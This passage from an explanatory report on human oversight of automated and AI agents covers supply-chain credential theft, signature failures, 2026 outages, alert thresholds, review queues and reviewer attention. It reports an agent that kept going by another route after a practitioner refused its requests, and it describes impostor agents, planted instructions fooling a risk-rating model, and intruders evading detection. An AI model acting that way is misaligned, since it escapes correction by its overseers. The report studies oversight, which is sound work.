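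According to BoostSecurity Labs, outside researchers found LiteLLM another way, starting from a clue about how popular the next target was. One of them, Rami McCarthy, identified the package, and within hours he had published details of the malicious code and connected the attack to Trivy.

People responded quickly and effectively, with an AI agent doing some of the analysis. But as with xz Utils, the response depended on an accidental slowdown. If not for the bug, the credentials on McMahon's laptop might have been stolen without his noticing.

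The quick discovery came only in the final stage of the attack, the period on PyPI, according to an August 2026 analysis reported by SOCRadar. The analysis traces five days of credential theft that began with the Trivy compromise and exposed more than 2,500 organisations. Removing LiteLLM did not end the danger, because the attackers still had any credentials they had copied. Each victim had to replace every secret that an affected machine could reach.

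### What encryption and signatures protect

Encryption would stop someone on the retailer's network from reading customers' addresses as they passed between agents. But it would not have protected Drift's customers, because an online service gives readable records to any program that presents a valid token.

A digital signature protects against tampering and forgery, and the message itself can be public. The sender has two mathematically linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to give to everyone else. The procedure has two steps:

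signature = sign(private key, message)

verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

If anyone changes one character of the message, the second step returns "invalid". Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for the new message. Many login tokens are short signed statements that the holder is a certain user until a certain time. A service checks the signature and the expiry time before letting the holder in.

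The check shows that the right private key signed the message and that nobody has altered the message since. None of its three inputs identifies who used the key, so a message signed with a stolen key still passes. The check also doesn't test whether the message is true. If the retailer's reporting agent signs a record revenue figure based on the faulty price file, the signature will be valid.

### How the protection fails

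An outdated cipher can fail because computers have become fast enough to try every key. DES, an American standard from the 1970s, used 56-bit keys, which have about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values. Hardware that tests a trillion keys a second could try them all in 20 hours. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the same hardware would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them. An eavesdropper can also record messages now and decrypt them years later, when faster hardware is available.

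A long key is still weak if it is generated from something easy to guess. The retailer's key came from its installation date, so an outsider who can narrow that date to the past ten years has only about 3,650 keys to try.

Developers sometimes write a key directly into an app or its source code. Everyone who downloads the app then has a copy of the key, which anyone who can examine the file may be able to extract. Replacing the key means updating every copy of the app. The clean-up after the Drift thefts included replacing secrets found in code and adding tools to keep new ones out. Someone reading the code can spot this mistake before release, so it is one of the few encryption failures suited to ordinary human review.

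Messages between agents may have no protection. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker copies a genuine agent's description and uses it to register a fake agent. Other agents accept the fake agent and send it their instructions, which the attacker can read or alter.

Encryption alone doesn't solve that problem, because the agents would encrypt their messages for the impostor. Sotiropoulos recommends that agents sign their messages and prove their identities to each other before exchanging anything. He calls the methods for establishing agents' identities "emerging but immature".

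Even a signed message can cause harm if someone resends it. Suppose an outsider records a genuine, signed instruction to refund a customer $35, then sends it to the retailer's billing agent ten more times. Every copy carries a valid signature. To prevent this, each message needs a unique number, and the billing agent must refuse any number it has already processed.

Encrypted messages leak some information even when the encryption works, because it hides the words of a message but usually not its approximate size or the time it was sent. Chatbots often send an answer in small pieces as they generate it, which leaves a pattern in the encrypted traffic. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, which infers the topic of a conversation from these patterns. The eavesdropper only has to watch the network, so the conversation looks normal to anyone reviewing it.

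### When a forged token passes every check

Stealing a signing key can be worse than stealing tokens. The Drift intruder stole tokens that Salesloft had stored, and Salesloft could cancel them. Someone with a signing key can create new tokens for any account the key covers, and services will accept those tokens until they stop trusting the key.

In a case that came to light in 2023 and did not involve an AI system, Microsoft lost control of a signing key. Intruders used the key to forge login tokens that Microsoft's service accepted as genuine, which let them into US State Department email. State Department staff discovered the intrusion when they examined an alert about unusual mailbox access.

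This case is a success for human review, but it also shows how little evidence reviewers have to work with. Nobody could have found the forgery by inspecting a token more carefully, because a token signed with the real key is valid by definition. The staff could notice only that someone was using the mailboxes in an unusual way, and to do that they needed software that recorded the access and raised an alert.

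Stolen tokens create the same problem. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, says such attacks often go undetected because the intruder stays within a legitimate user's existing access. A person approving each of Drift's actions at Cloudflare would have seen an authorised connection reading records it was allowed to read. The connection's origin and the amount of data it copied were more suspicious.

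Intruders can reduce these side effects. The intruder at Cloudflare looked up Salesforce's request limits, which Cloudflare believes was to avoid detection. The intruder also deleted the copying job, which removed the main evidence, but investigators could still piece together the theft from other logs.

To make theft harder, Cloudflare recommends narrower permissions, restrictions on where a token will work, and alerts for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places. An alert for the first unfamiliar login would have given its staff more than four days to respond, but an alert for large exports would have given them little time because the copying took about three minutes.

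Cloudflare also decided to make weekly replacements of the credentials for services connected to its Salesforce account, but the intruder went from first login to final theft in less than a week.

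## Can people act in time when an automated change fails?

The intruder who copied Cloudflare's support cases took five days from first login to theft. A faulty change to a live system can leave people much less time to respond, because every machine that received the change may fail in the same way.

Whether anyone can act in time depends on when the fault enters the system, when a sign of it appears, when somebody understands the cause, and when the harm stops. A long wait before the first sign doesn't help a reviewer, because there is nothing to see yet. Once the harm has begun, it grows with every hour spent on diagnosis and repair.

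The table compares two failures from November 2026 with three older cases.

| Failure | Fault entered | First sign | Someone understood the cause | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | An update in July | 12 November, 16:20 UTC | By the time engineers wrote a repair | 13 November, 16:10 UTC |
| US air traffic network, 2026 | 13 November, during work on a router | About 3:30 p.m. Eastern time that day | Partly, during the halt to flights | Departures resumed after more than four hours |
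| Stock market crash, 2010 | 2:32 p.m., when a fund's selling program started | Within minutes, as prices fell | After an official investigation | Most shares were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m. |
| xz Utils backdoor, 2024 | Late February | A test warning some weeks later | By 29 March | Developers had a fix within hours |
| Poisoned LiteLLM package, 2026 | 24 March, 10:52 UTC | A frozen laptop, by 11:09 | Within about three hours | PyPI withdrew the package, but stolen credentials still worked |

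The Microsoft outage times come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. They mark when customers lost and regained service, so engineers may have seen signs of strain earlier.

Stopping the harm does not always require understanding it. In 2010 an automatic pause steadied prices long before investigators could explain the crash.

### Three months without a sign

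In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway servers that pass customers' traffic to Microsoft 365, its package of online office services, which includes the email service Exchange Online. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests, which simulate heavy traffic, and then ran worldwide without problems for more than three months.

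The defect involved locks, which programs use to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. While one task holds a lock, any other task that needs it has to wait. When too many tasks compete for a lock, a server can exhaust its processor and memory while getting little done. This gets worse on machines with more processor cores, because they run more tasks at the same time. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.

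In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames the outage on this defect and three conditions that coincided on 12 November. Planned maintenance had taken some gateway servers out of service, traffic from the meetings and chat service Teams had moved to Exchange Online's gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would not have caused an outage without the defect. According to Roda, Microsoft has also said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were responsible. The final report replaces the early explanation she relied on, which traced the fault to a network capacity upgrade.

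When one server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the next healthy one, which then hit the same defect. The arithmetic is simple:

load per server = total traffic ÷ servers still running

Suppose 100 servers share the traffic equally, and the defect makes a server fail if its load exceeds 80 units. The 14 missing servers match the "nearly 14%" of capacity in Microsoft's preliminary report, but the other numbers are invented.

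| Situation | Total traffic | Servers running | Load per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6,000 | 100 | 60.0 |
| 14 servers out of service | 6,000 | 86 | 69.8 |
| Teams adds 10% to the traffic | 6,600 | 86 | 76.7 |
| The daily peak adds another 5% | 6,930 | 86 | 80.6 |
| 10 servers have failed | 6,930 | 76 | 91.2 |
| 66 servers have failed | 6,930 | 20 | 346.5 |

Nothing fails until all three conditions are present. After that, every failure pushes the remaining servers further over the limit. Someone asked to approve either the maintenance or the move of Teams traffic would have seen plenty of spare capacity. The real outage reached its worst point within two hours, with more than 80% of the servers unresponsive.

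Recovery was slow for a related reason. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explains in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) that returning servers "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic". In the invented example, 20 servers can safely handle only 1,600 of the 6,930 units of traffic, so the system would have to turn away 77% while engineers brought the other servers back. Microsoft acknowledged that its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure.

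The long delay before the first sign of the defect made it harder to fix. Lamanna said Microsoft's usual methods, including rollback, could not quickly reverse a defect that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the affected part of Windows to its earlier state.

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes by Microsoft's count. Redmond (2026) writes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email began to return after nearly 18 hours. Customers could do little to speed up the recovery, and Microsoft was slow to notify them. Its first notice went out about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began, according to a Neowin article quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

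The same article describes how the outage disrupted Microsoft's security checks. A tool that removes malicious emails after delivery worked late because it lacked current threat information. Some users who clicked a link that Microsoft would normally check first may have seen an option to skip the check. An outage can therefore weaken the safeguards a company would rely on if an attacker exploited the confusion.

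### Halting the flights

The next day, a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) threatened people's safety. The failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The agency responded with a ground stop, an order that keeps departing aircraft on the ground.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy pointed to this work the following day. He said a router there had started flooding other routers in the air traffic control system. Duffy said the contractor was replacing that router, but the FAA's investigation has focused on a newly installed one.

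*What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the FAA measured the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The agency believes this may have overwhelmed old equipment. Aircraft communications and radar feeds became unstable, reportedly affecting more than half of the 22 centres that mainly handle high-altitude flights.

Some people suspected AI of causing the outage because the FAA had expanded SMART, an AI-powered air traffic planning system, nationwide three days earlier. Officials did not link the outage to SMART, according to Roda, and a faulty router is enough to explain it.

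At that rate, the network received at least 12,000 connection attempts a minute. No person could have checked each one, but people could still make two useful decisions.

The FAA's managers stopped departures, which they could do without knowing what was wrong with the network. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all of them landed safely. L3Harris then blocked all traffic from the two places where the flood might have started, a radio facility in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas. This stabilised the network without the contractor needing to establish which site was responsible.

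Both decisions had drawbacks. The FAA counted more than 12,000 cancelled flights that Friday, and Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, puts the eventual total at nearly 20,000. Airlines were still moving crews and aircraft back into position days later. But the FAA could hold departures for as long as it needed because parked aircraft are safe, whereas it could not have halted planes already in the air in the same way.

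The agency normally has a faster remedy, which is to switch to a backup when a radio frequency fails. This seldom takes more than 60 seconds, but it depends on the backup still working, and in this case the frequency and its backup shared one network.

After investigators identified a likely cause, the FAA stopped installing new routers and disabled the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. These steps came too late to help Friday's passengers, but they may prevent the same failure elsewhere.

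### Rushed fixes for flaws that AI found

That week, customers of several large US banks also had trouble with their accounts, Apple Pay went down, and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, lost its internal network for classified information.

The Washington Sun soon published an explanation involving AI, which *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with private talks, who said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried security fixes caused the outages. Banks and agencies now use AI models to search their own systems for flaws, which they want to repair before attackers with similar tools find them. According to the sources, so many fixes at once temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

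The administration was more guarded in public and said the outages were not connected. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that "new technology" had overwhelmed very old computer systems, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. Mullin also said with "98 percent certainty" that there had been no cyberattack. His description could fit rushed fixes, but it fits the FAA's router just as well.

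Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) finds that explanations from the FAA, the NSA and JPMorgan contradict unnamed sources. It rates two of the three claims it examined unproven and the third misleading.

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked badly applied fixes to the NSA and bank outages, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the recent outages. Neither spoke for an organisation that had suffered one of these failures, so the claim about the banks and the NSA is plausible but unconfirmed.

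Rushed fixes don't explain the FAA's failure well, because replacing copper lines is not a response to a software flaw. Microsoft's defect did arrive in a fix, but Roda, writing about a week after The Washington Sun's report, says nobody has linked that outage to AI. In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) say the whole wave of failures is most likely a consequence of powerful AI. Their own list of causes weakens that claim, because it puts the FAA's failure under updates to old systems and lists rushed fixes separately.

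Even if rushed fixes caused none of these outages, the growing number of fixes makes human review harder. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 security flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 a year later. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would have grown from 28 hours a month to 233, or nearly six working weeks. Few organisations use every product Microsoft repairs, but they also have fixes from other suppliers to install. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

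More fixes also mean more chances for something to break. If each of n fixes has an independent chance p of causing an outage, then

chance of at least one outage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each fix has a one in a thousand chance of causing an outage, 170 fixes give a 16% chance of at least one outage and 1,400 give a 75% chance. These percentages are only illustrative, because real fixes are not independent and suppliers usually bundle many together. The risk per fix may also rise when people are in a hurry. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

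Adding an approval step might not help. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, points out that the person approving a fix sees a recommendation but not the other systems the fix would affect. They might approve 1,400 fixes carefully and still miss the one that breaks something else.

Delaying a fix is also risky, because attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Suppose the hypothetical retailer's AI tool finds a flaw in the payment software, and each day without a fix carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 million theft. A day's delay then costs $1,000 on average, but testing the fix makes a $100,000 outage less likely.

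| Testing before release | Chance of an outage | Average cost of outages | Average cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| One day | 1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Three days | 0.5% | $500 | $3,000 | $3,500 |

On these made-up figures, one day of testing is best. If thieves were already using the flaw and the daily chance of a theft rose to 1%, each day's delay would cost $10,000, and the retailer should install the fix immediately. Requiring a full review before every fix would therefore be unwise, as would requiring every fix to go out the same day.

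Steinhauer expects the surge to peak and then subside as organisations repair the underlying flaws. He compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The comparison fits planned outages, but not unplanned ones, where people discover that a repair has disrupted something it was not meant to affect.

### When a person can help

People have the most time to act before a change is released. At Microsoft in July, the useful question was whether the test machines resembled the ones in service. Someone had to think of asking it, but answering it didn't require speed or, probably, a close reading of the code. Once a company knows to check this, software can compare the two sets of machines before every later release while people look for other gaps in the tests.

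The retailer's new price file would be easier to check, because comparing ten prices with last month's takes only a few minutes.

After release, people can help if the harm builds up slowly and they are watching something connected to the fault. The retailer can cancel the excess kettles until the supplier ships them. Some administrative errors go on for years, leaving plenty of time to act if anyone looks. A slow build-up helps less if the warning looks harmless. Part of Microsoft's gateway capacity was already out of service the day before the outage, but Lamanna said this "had no impact on its own".

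In a fast failure, diagnosis usually takes too long, so the best thing a person can do is halt the system. Suppose a billing agent is making 60 wrong charges an hour when the first customer complains. If a manager stops it within 15 minutes, it makes at most 15 more wrong charges, compared with 120 if the manager first spends two hours finding the cause.

Halting early means accepting some false alarms. It is worth doing when

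chance that the fault is real × cost of carrying on > cost of halting

If an hour of wrong charges would cost the retailer $20,000 in refunds and lost customers, and an hour's pause would cost $500 in sales, the manager should halt the agent whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2.5%. Most halts at that threshold would turn out unnecessary, so the manager needs permission to stop the agent on suspicion alone, without complaints from the employer if the prices were right.

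The FAA's pause was far more expensive, but continuing could have led to a collision. Halting would have helped Microsoft's customers less, because they would have lost their email either way. Turning most of them away early might still have kept some servers running and shortened the outage, but someone would have had to decide to do so within the first two hours, while the servers were still failing.

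## Do the faulty outputs reach a reviewer?

People can't correct a faulty output they never see, even if the failure unfolds slowly. Companies whose agents take many actions can rarely have people check them all, because it would take too long. If the hypothetical retailer's agents took 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spent 33 seconds on each, reviewing one day's actions would take about 92 hours, or more than eleven eight-hour shifts.

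The 33 seconds comes from a trial in which Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. It is the median time the volunteers took when the screen explained what the action would do in light of the agent's earlier steps. With an ordinary approval prompt, they took about 16 seconds but let through more harmful actions. Multiplying the median by 10,000 probably underestimates the total time, since a few difficult cases take much longer than the rest.

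The retailer would therefore use a detector, a program that picks out suspicious actions, and have people review only those.

### Where to set the threshold

A typical detector scores how suspicious each action looks and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily actions are harmful, and the detector has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Each day it flags

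10 × 0.90 = 9 harmful actions

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless actions

Those 109 actions take about an hour to review. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones among them, review stops 4.5 of the 10 harmful actions on an average day. The detector misses one, and the reviewer sees the other 4.5 but lets them through.

The detector wrongly flags just 1% of harmless actions, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so only about 8% of the flagged actions are harmful. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental statistical obstacle to sorting alerts.

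Moving the threshold might change the results like this:

| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Actions flagged | Review time | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 17 | 9 minutes | 3.5 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 109 | 1 hour | 4.5 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 1,009 | 9 hours | 4.95 |

The low threshold takes eight more hours of work a day than the middle threshold and stops less than half an extra harmful action. Even that gain depends on reviewers staying equally careful with nine times as much to read. If the share they caught fell from 50% to 45%, they would stop fewer harmful actions than they would with the middle threshold.

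A better detector can improve both rates at once. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules that security teams use to detect attacks, reports that broad rules significantly increase analysts' workload, but shows that one team could reduce its workload without losing coverage by designing the rules more carefully.

### What security teams face

The best evidence on how much flagged work people can handle comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), 85% of respondents named alerts from security software on individual devices as their main trigger for responding to an incident.

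*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) examines four years of alerts from one monitoring tool at a US supercomputing centre. The tool produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine. Reviewing even 24,000 alerts at 33 seconds each would take 220 hours a day, though from 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of them.

Only about 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, so the retailer's 8% may be optimistic. However, one attack can set off many alerts. An intruder who broke into a server in November 2021 triggered more than a thousand, and an analyst needed to take only one of them seriously to notice the attack. A single forged refund would give the retailer's reviewer at most one chance to catch it.

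Almost half of the alerts were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected something that the organisation had a good reason to allow. An example is a warning about outdated software that a company keeps because an old system needs it. A more accurate detector would still raise these alerts unless somebody configured it to make an exception.

The centre runs an unusually open network for researchers, so its numbers may not apply elsewhere. Recent surveys report fewer alerts, but teams still can't investigate them all. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigate 37% of them. That is about 230 investigations per person in an eight-hour day, or roughly two minutes per investigation.

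Two minutes is too short for much of an investigation. A thorough one takes about 75 minutes on average, according to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026). The median organisation in that survey received about 100 alerts a day, which would take 125 hours to investigate thoroughly. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60% of 250 survey respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a damaging incident. Both surveys came from security vendors, which benefit if the problem looks large, but the supercomputing centre's records also suggest that it is.

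Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded teams of analysts that suppress whole categories of alerts or read only those the software labels severe, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. These gaps can last because suppressions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026).

Ranking alerts by risk is a better way to choose which ones to review than setting a fixed threshold. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that a fixed threshold usually sends analysts too many alerts or too few. They suggest that analysts start with the riskiest alert and work down the list until they run out of time. Their method scores an alert higher if, for example, its type is rare or several types of alert occur on the same machine within a short time.

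Across eight sets of alerts, this method ranked a random true alert above a random false one about 92% of the time, compared with 72% for ranking by the software's severity labels and 50% for chance. Most of the data came from test networks with staged attacks, so the method may do less well against intruders trying to avoid notice.

### How a queue gets out of control

Flagged actions also have to reach a reviewer soon enough. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for waiting times to people who check AI outputs. For a single reviewer and requests that arrive at random, it is

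average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here ρ (rho) is the number of requests per hour divided by the number the reviewer can finish per hour. The quantity v measures how much review times vary. It is 0 if every review takes equally long, and larger if a few take much longer than the rest.

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per request on average, and so can finish 12 an hour, and v is 1.

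| Requests per hour | ρ | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 5 minutes |
| 9.6 | 0.80 | 20 minutes |
| 10.8 | 0.90 | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 0.95 | 95 minutes |
| 11.88 | 0.99 | More than 8 hours |
| 12 or more | 1 or more | Grows without limit |

If 14 requests arrive every hour, the backlog grows by two an hour. Delays become serious well before requests exceed what the reviewer can handle, because requests come in bunches and a reviewer with little spare time can't clear one bunch before the next arrives. The retailer would have this problem if it set aside exactly one hour a day for its 109 flagged actions.

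A few very long reviews lengthen the waits even if the average review still takes five minutes. If v rose from 1 to 3, every finite wait in the table would double.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. Time spent on one output delays all the others, so it becomes rational to approve more of them unread. Some of the errors reviewers miss then come back as complaints or repairs, which add to the queue. This result comes from mathematics, not from observing real reviewers, but the security teams' shortcuts fit it well.

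The acceptable wait for review depends on the action. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, points out that review is too slow if it comes after the action can no longer be undone. He proposes that the system refuse any action that no reviewer can reach in time. In his example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a decision and is refused if none comes. This stops harmful actions from going through unreviewed when the queue is full, but sound orders are also refused when reviewers are too busy to decide in time.

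### Reviewing by level of risk

Reid and colleagues recommend three remedies for overloaded reviewers, the first of which is to reserve human review for the riskiest actions. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends a version of this in which agents may read data without approval but need one person's approval for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean more than one reviewer.

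AWS advises companies to assign the risk levels with fixed rules. A language model that reads the same emails or web pages as the agent could follow the same planted instructions and mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

When outputs are sorted by risk, faults in the low-risk group never reach a reviewer. If two of the retailer's ten harmful actions were in that group, review would stop 3.6 a day instead of 4.5, even with the same detector and reviewer. *Alert fatigue is costing you*, from the security vendor Intezer, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed security incidents began with alerts labelled low-severity or informational. Intezer estimates that this amounts to about 50 missed threats a year in a typical large organisation. The other 99% or so began with alerts labelled as more severe, so sorting by risk seems to work fairly well for security alerts. It may work less well for AI agents,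 because companies have much less experience of which agent actions cause harm.

Companies can reduce the load further with standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an action that someone has approved once. AWS warns that the person then exercises judgement when granting the approval rather than before each action, and that a grant covering every action of one type effectively ends oversight of that type. People readily make such grants. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

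### Limiting the reviewers' workload

For the limit on each reviewer's workload, Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting, how quickly reviewers approve them and how often they overrule the agent. A sudden rise in approvals per hour may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

A limit on reviewers' hours alone doesn't stop the queue from growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this point about an institution that caps its examiners' time at, for example, 100 hours a week. To keep the backlog bounded, it must also restrict how many cases enter the queue. The delay is easy to estimate:

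average wait = backlog ÷ cases finished per hour

With 60 requests waiting and 12 finished an hour, the average request waits five hours.

When the load passes the limit, a company can also add reviewers. In the table's example of 11.4 requests an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average wait from 95 minutes to about a minute and a half. Each reviewer would then have nothing to review for slightly more than half of the day, which looks wasteful. If a manager filled that time with other duties, the delays would return unless the reviewers could drop those duties whenever a request arrived.

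### Planting faults

The third remedy, planting faults, can show whether the other two are working, but what it tests depends on where the company plants them. Forged refunds added to the reviewer's queue test only the reviewer, who would catch 50% of them in the retailer's example. If the company adds them before the detector, they test the whole process, which would catch 45%.

Measuring the catch rate precisely requires many planted faults. If staff catch 20 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either way would take nearly 370 planted faults, or more than three hours of extra review at 33 seconds each. Planting so many could also make reviewers more suspicious than usual. About half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' trial were harmful, and they warn that professionals who seldom see one may behave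 differently.

The test must not cause harm itself. Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The retailer would similarly have to make sure its billing agent never paid a planted refund.

### Faults that look normal

None of these remedies does much about the forged $35 refund. The detector gives it a low score because it looks normal, as the forged login tokens did to Microsoft's systems. A company that sorts by risk would probably let such a small payment through. Giving reviewers more time doesn't help if the refund never reaches them, and planted faults measure only known kinds of failure.

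Security teams can also miss what their monitoring tools don't flag. Yang and colleagues found that the monitoring tool's alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in their study. Crowley writes that sophisticated attackers often stay below the level that triggers an alert, so analysts have to search for them.

Reid and colleagues suggest regularly taking a sample of completed work and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened. A random sample can include faults that look normal, but reviewers will find them slowly. In the retailer's example, the detector leaves about 9,900 actions unflagged each day, and one of them is harmful. Reviewing a random 1% would take almost another hour a day, and the sample would include a harmful action about once every 100 days. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions they see would find one roughly every 200 days.

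## Do reviewers notice the fault?

In trials with AI agents, people caught anywhere from about 5% to 75% of harmful actions. The retailer example used a rate of 50% for the harmful actions a reviewer sees, which could be far too high or a little too low. Psychologists studied the same problem in control rooms, hospitals and airports long before AI agents existed, and their findings explain much of the variation.

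### Why attention fails

Bainbridge (1983) reports in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm should detect unlikely faults. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, and people stop watching a system closely once it has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

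She acknowledged that operators who run a process by hand notice odd readings if they use those readings in their own work. Freund found the xz backdoor in a similar way, while measuring the speed of a database. Someone who only approves an agent's requests has less reason to look closely.

Automation bias can also make a reviewer miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A related habit is complacency, or checking an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both and found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A programmer who answers approval prompts while writing code has to divide their attention in this way.

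Approval fatigue adds to this as prompts accumulate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusal.

Some people respond by giving up on review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, so even someone who read the prompt carefully would have approved it, but approval lets the agent run whatever code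 the script contains.

### Rare faults

People also miss rare things more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which people searched for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of trials and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of trials.

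Many real faults are rarer than 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. About 0.1% of the retailer's actions are harmful, so a reviewer who checked every action would have similar odds of spotting the harmful ones.

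Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session. The scans were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

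People seem to miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked this in 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets. Haste may matter too. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer targets when they could correct a response they had just given. The retailer could easily offer the same chance by holding each approved refund for a minute so that a reviewer can undo a hasty click. This would help only with faults the reviewer half noticed.

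Other remedies have a poor record. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and having two people search together. People found more of the rare targets only when they were given short bursts of common targets with feedback, and they also raised more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* covers a later attempt, planting extra targets. If this works for approval prompts, the forged refunds that a company plants to measure its reviewers would also keep them alert.

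Checking less when faults are rare can also be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who becomes more likely to find a fault the longer they look:

chance of finding a fault that is there = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

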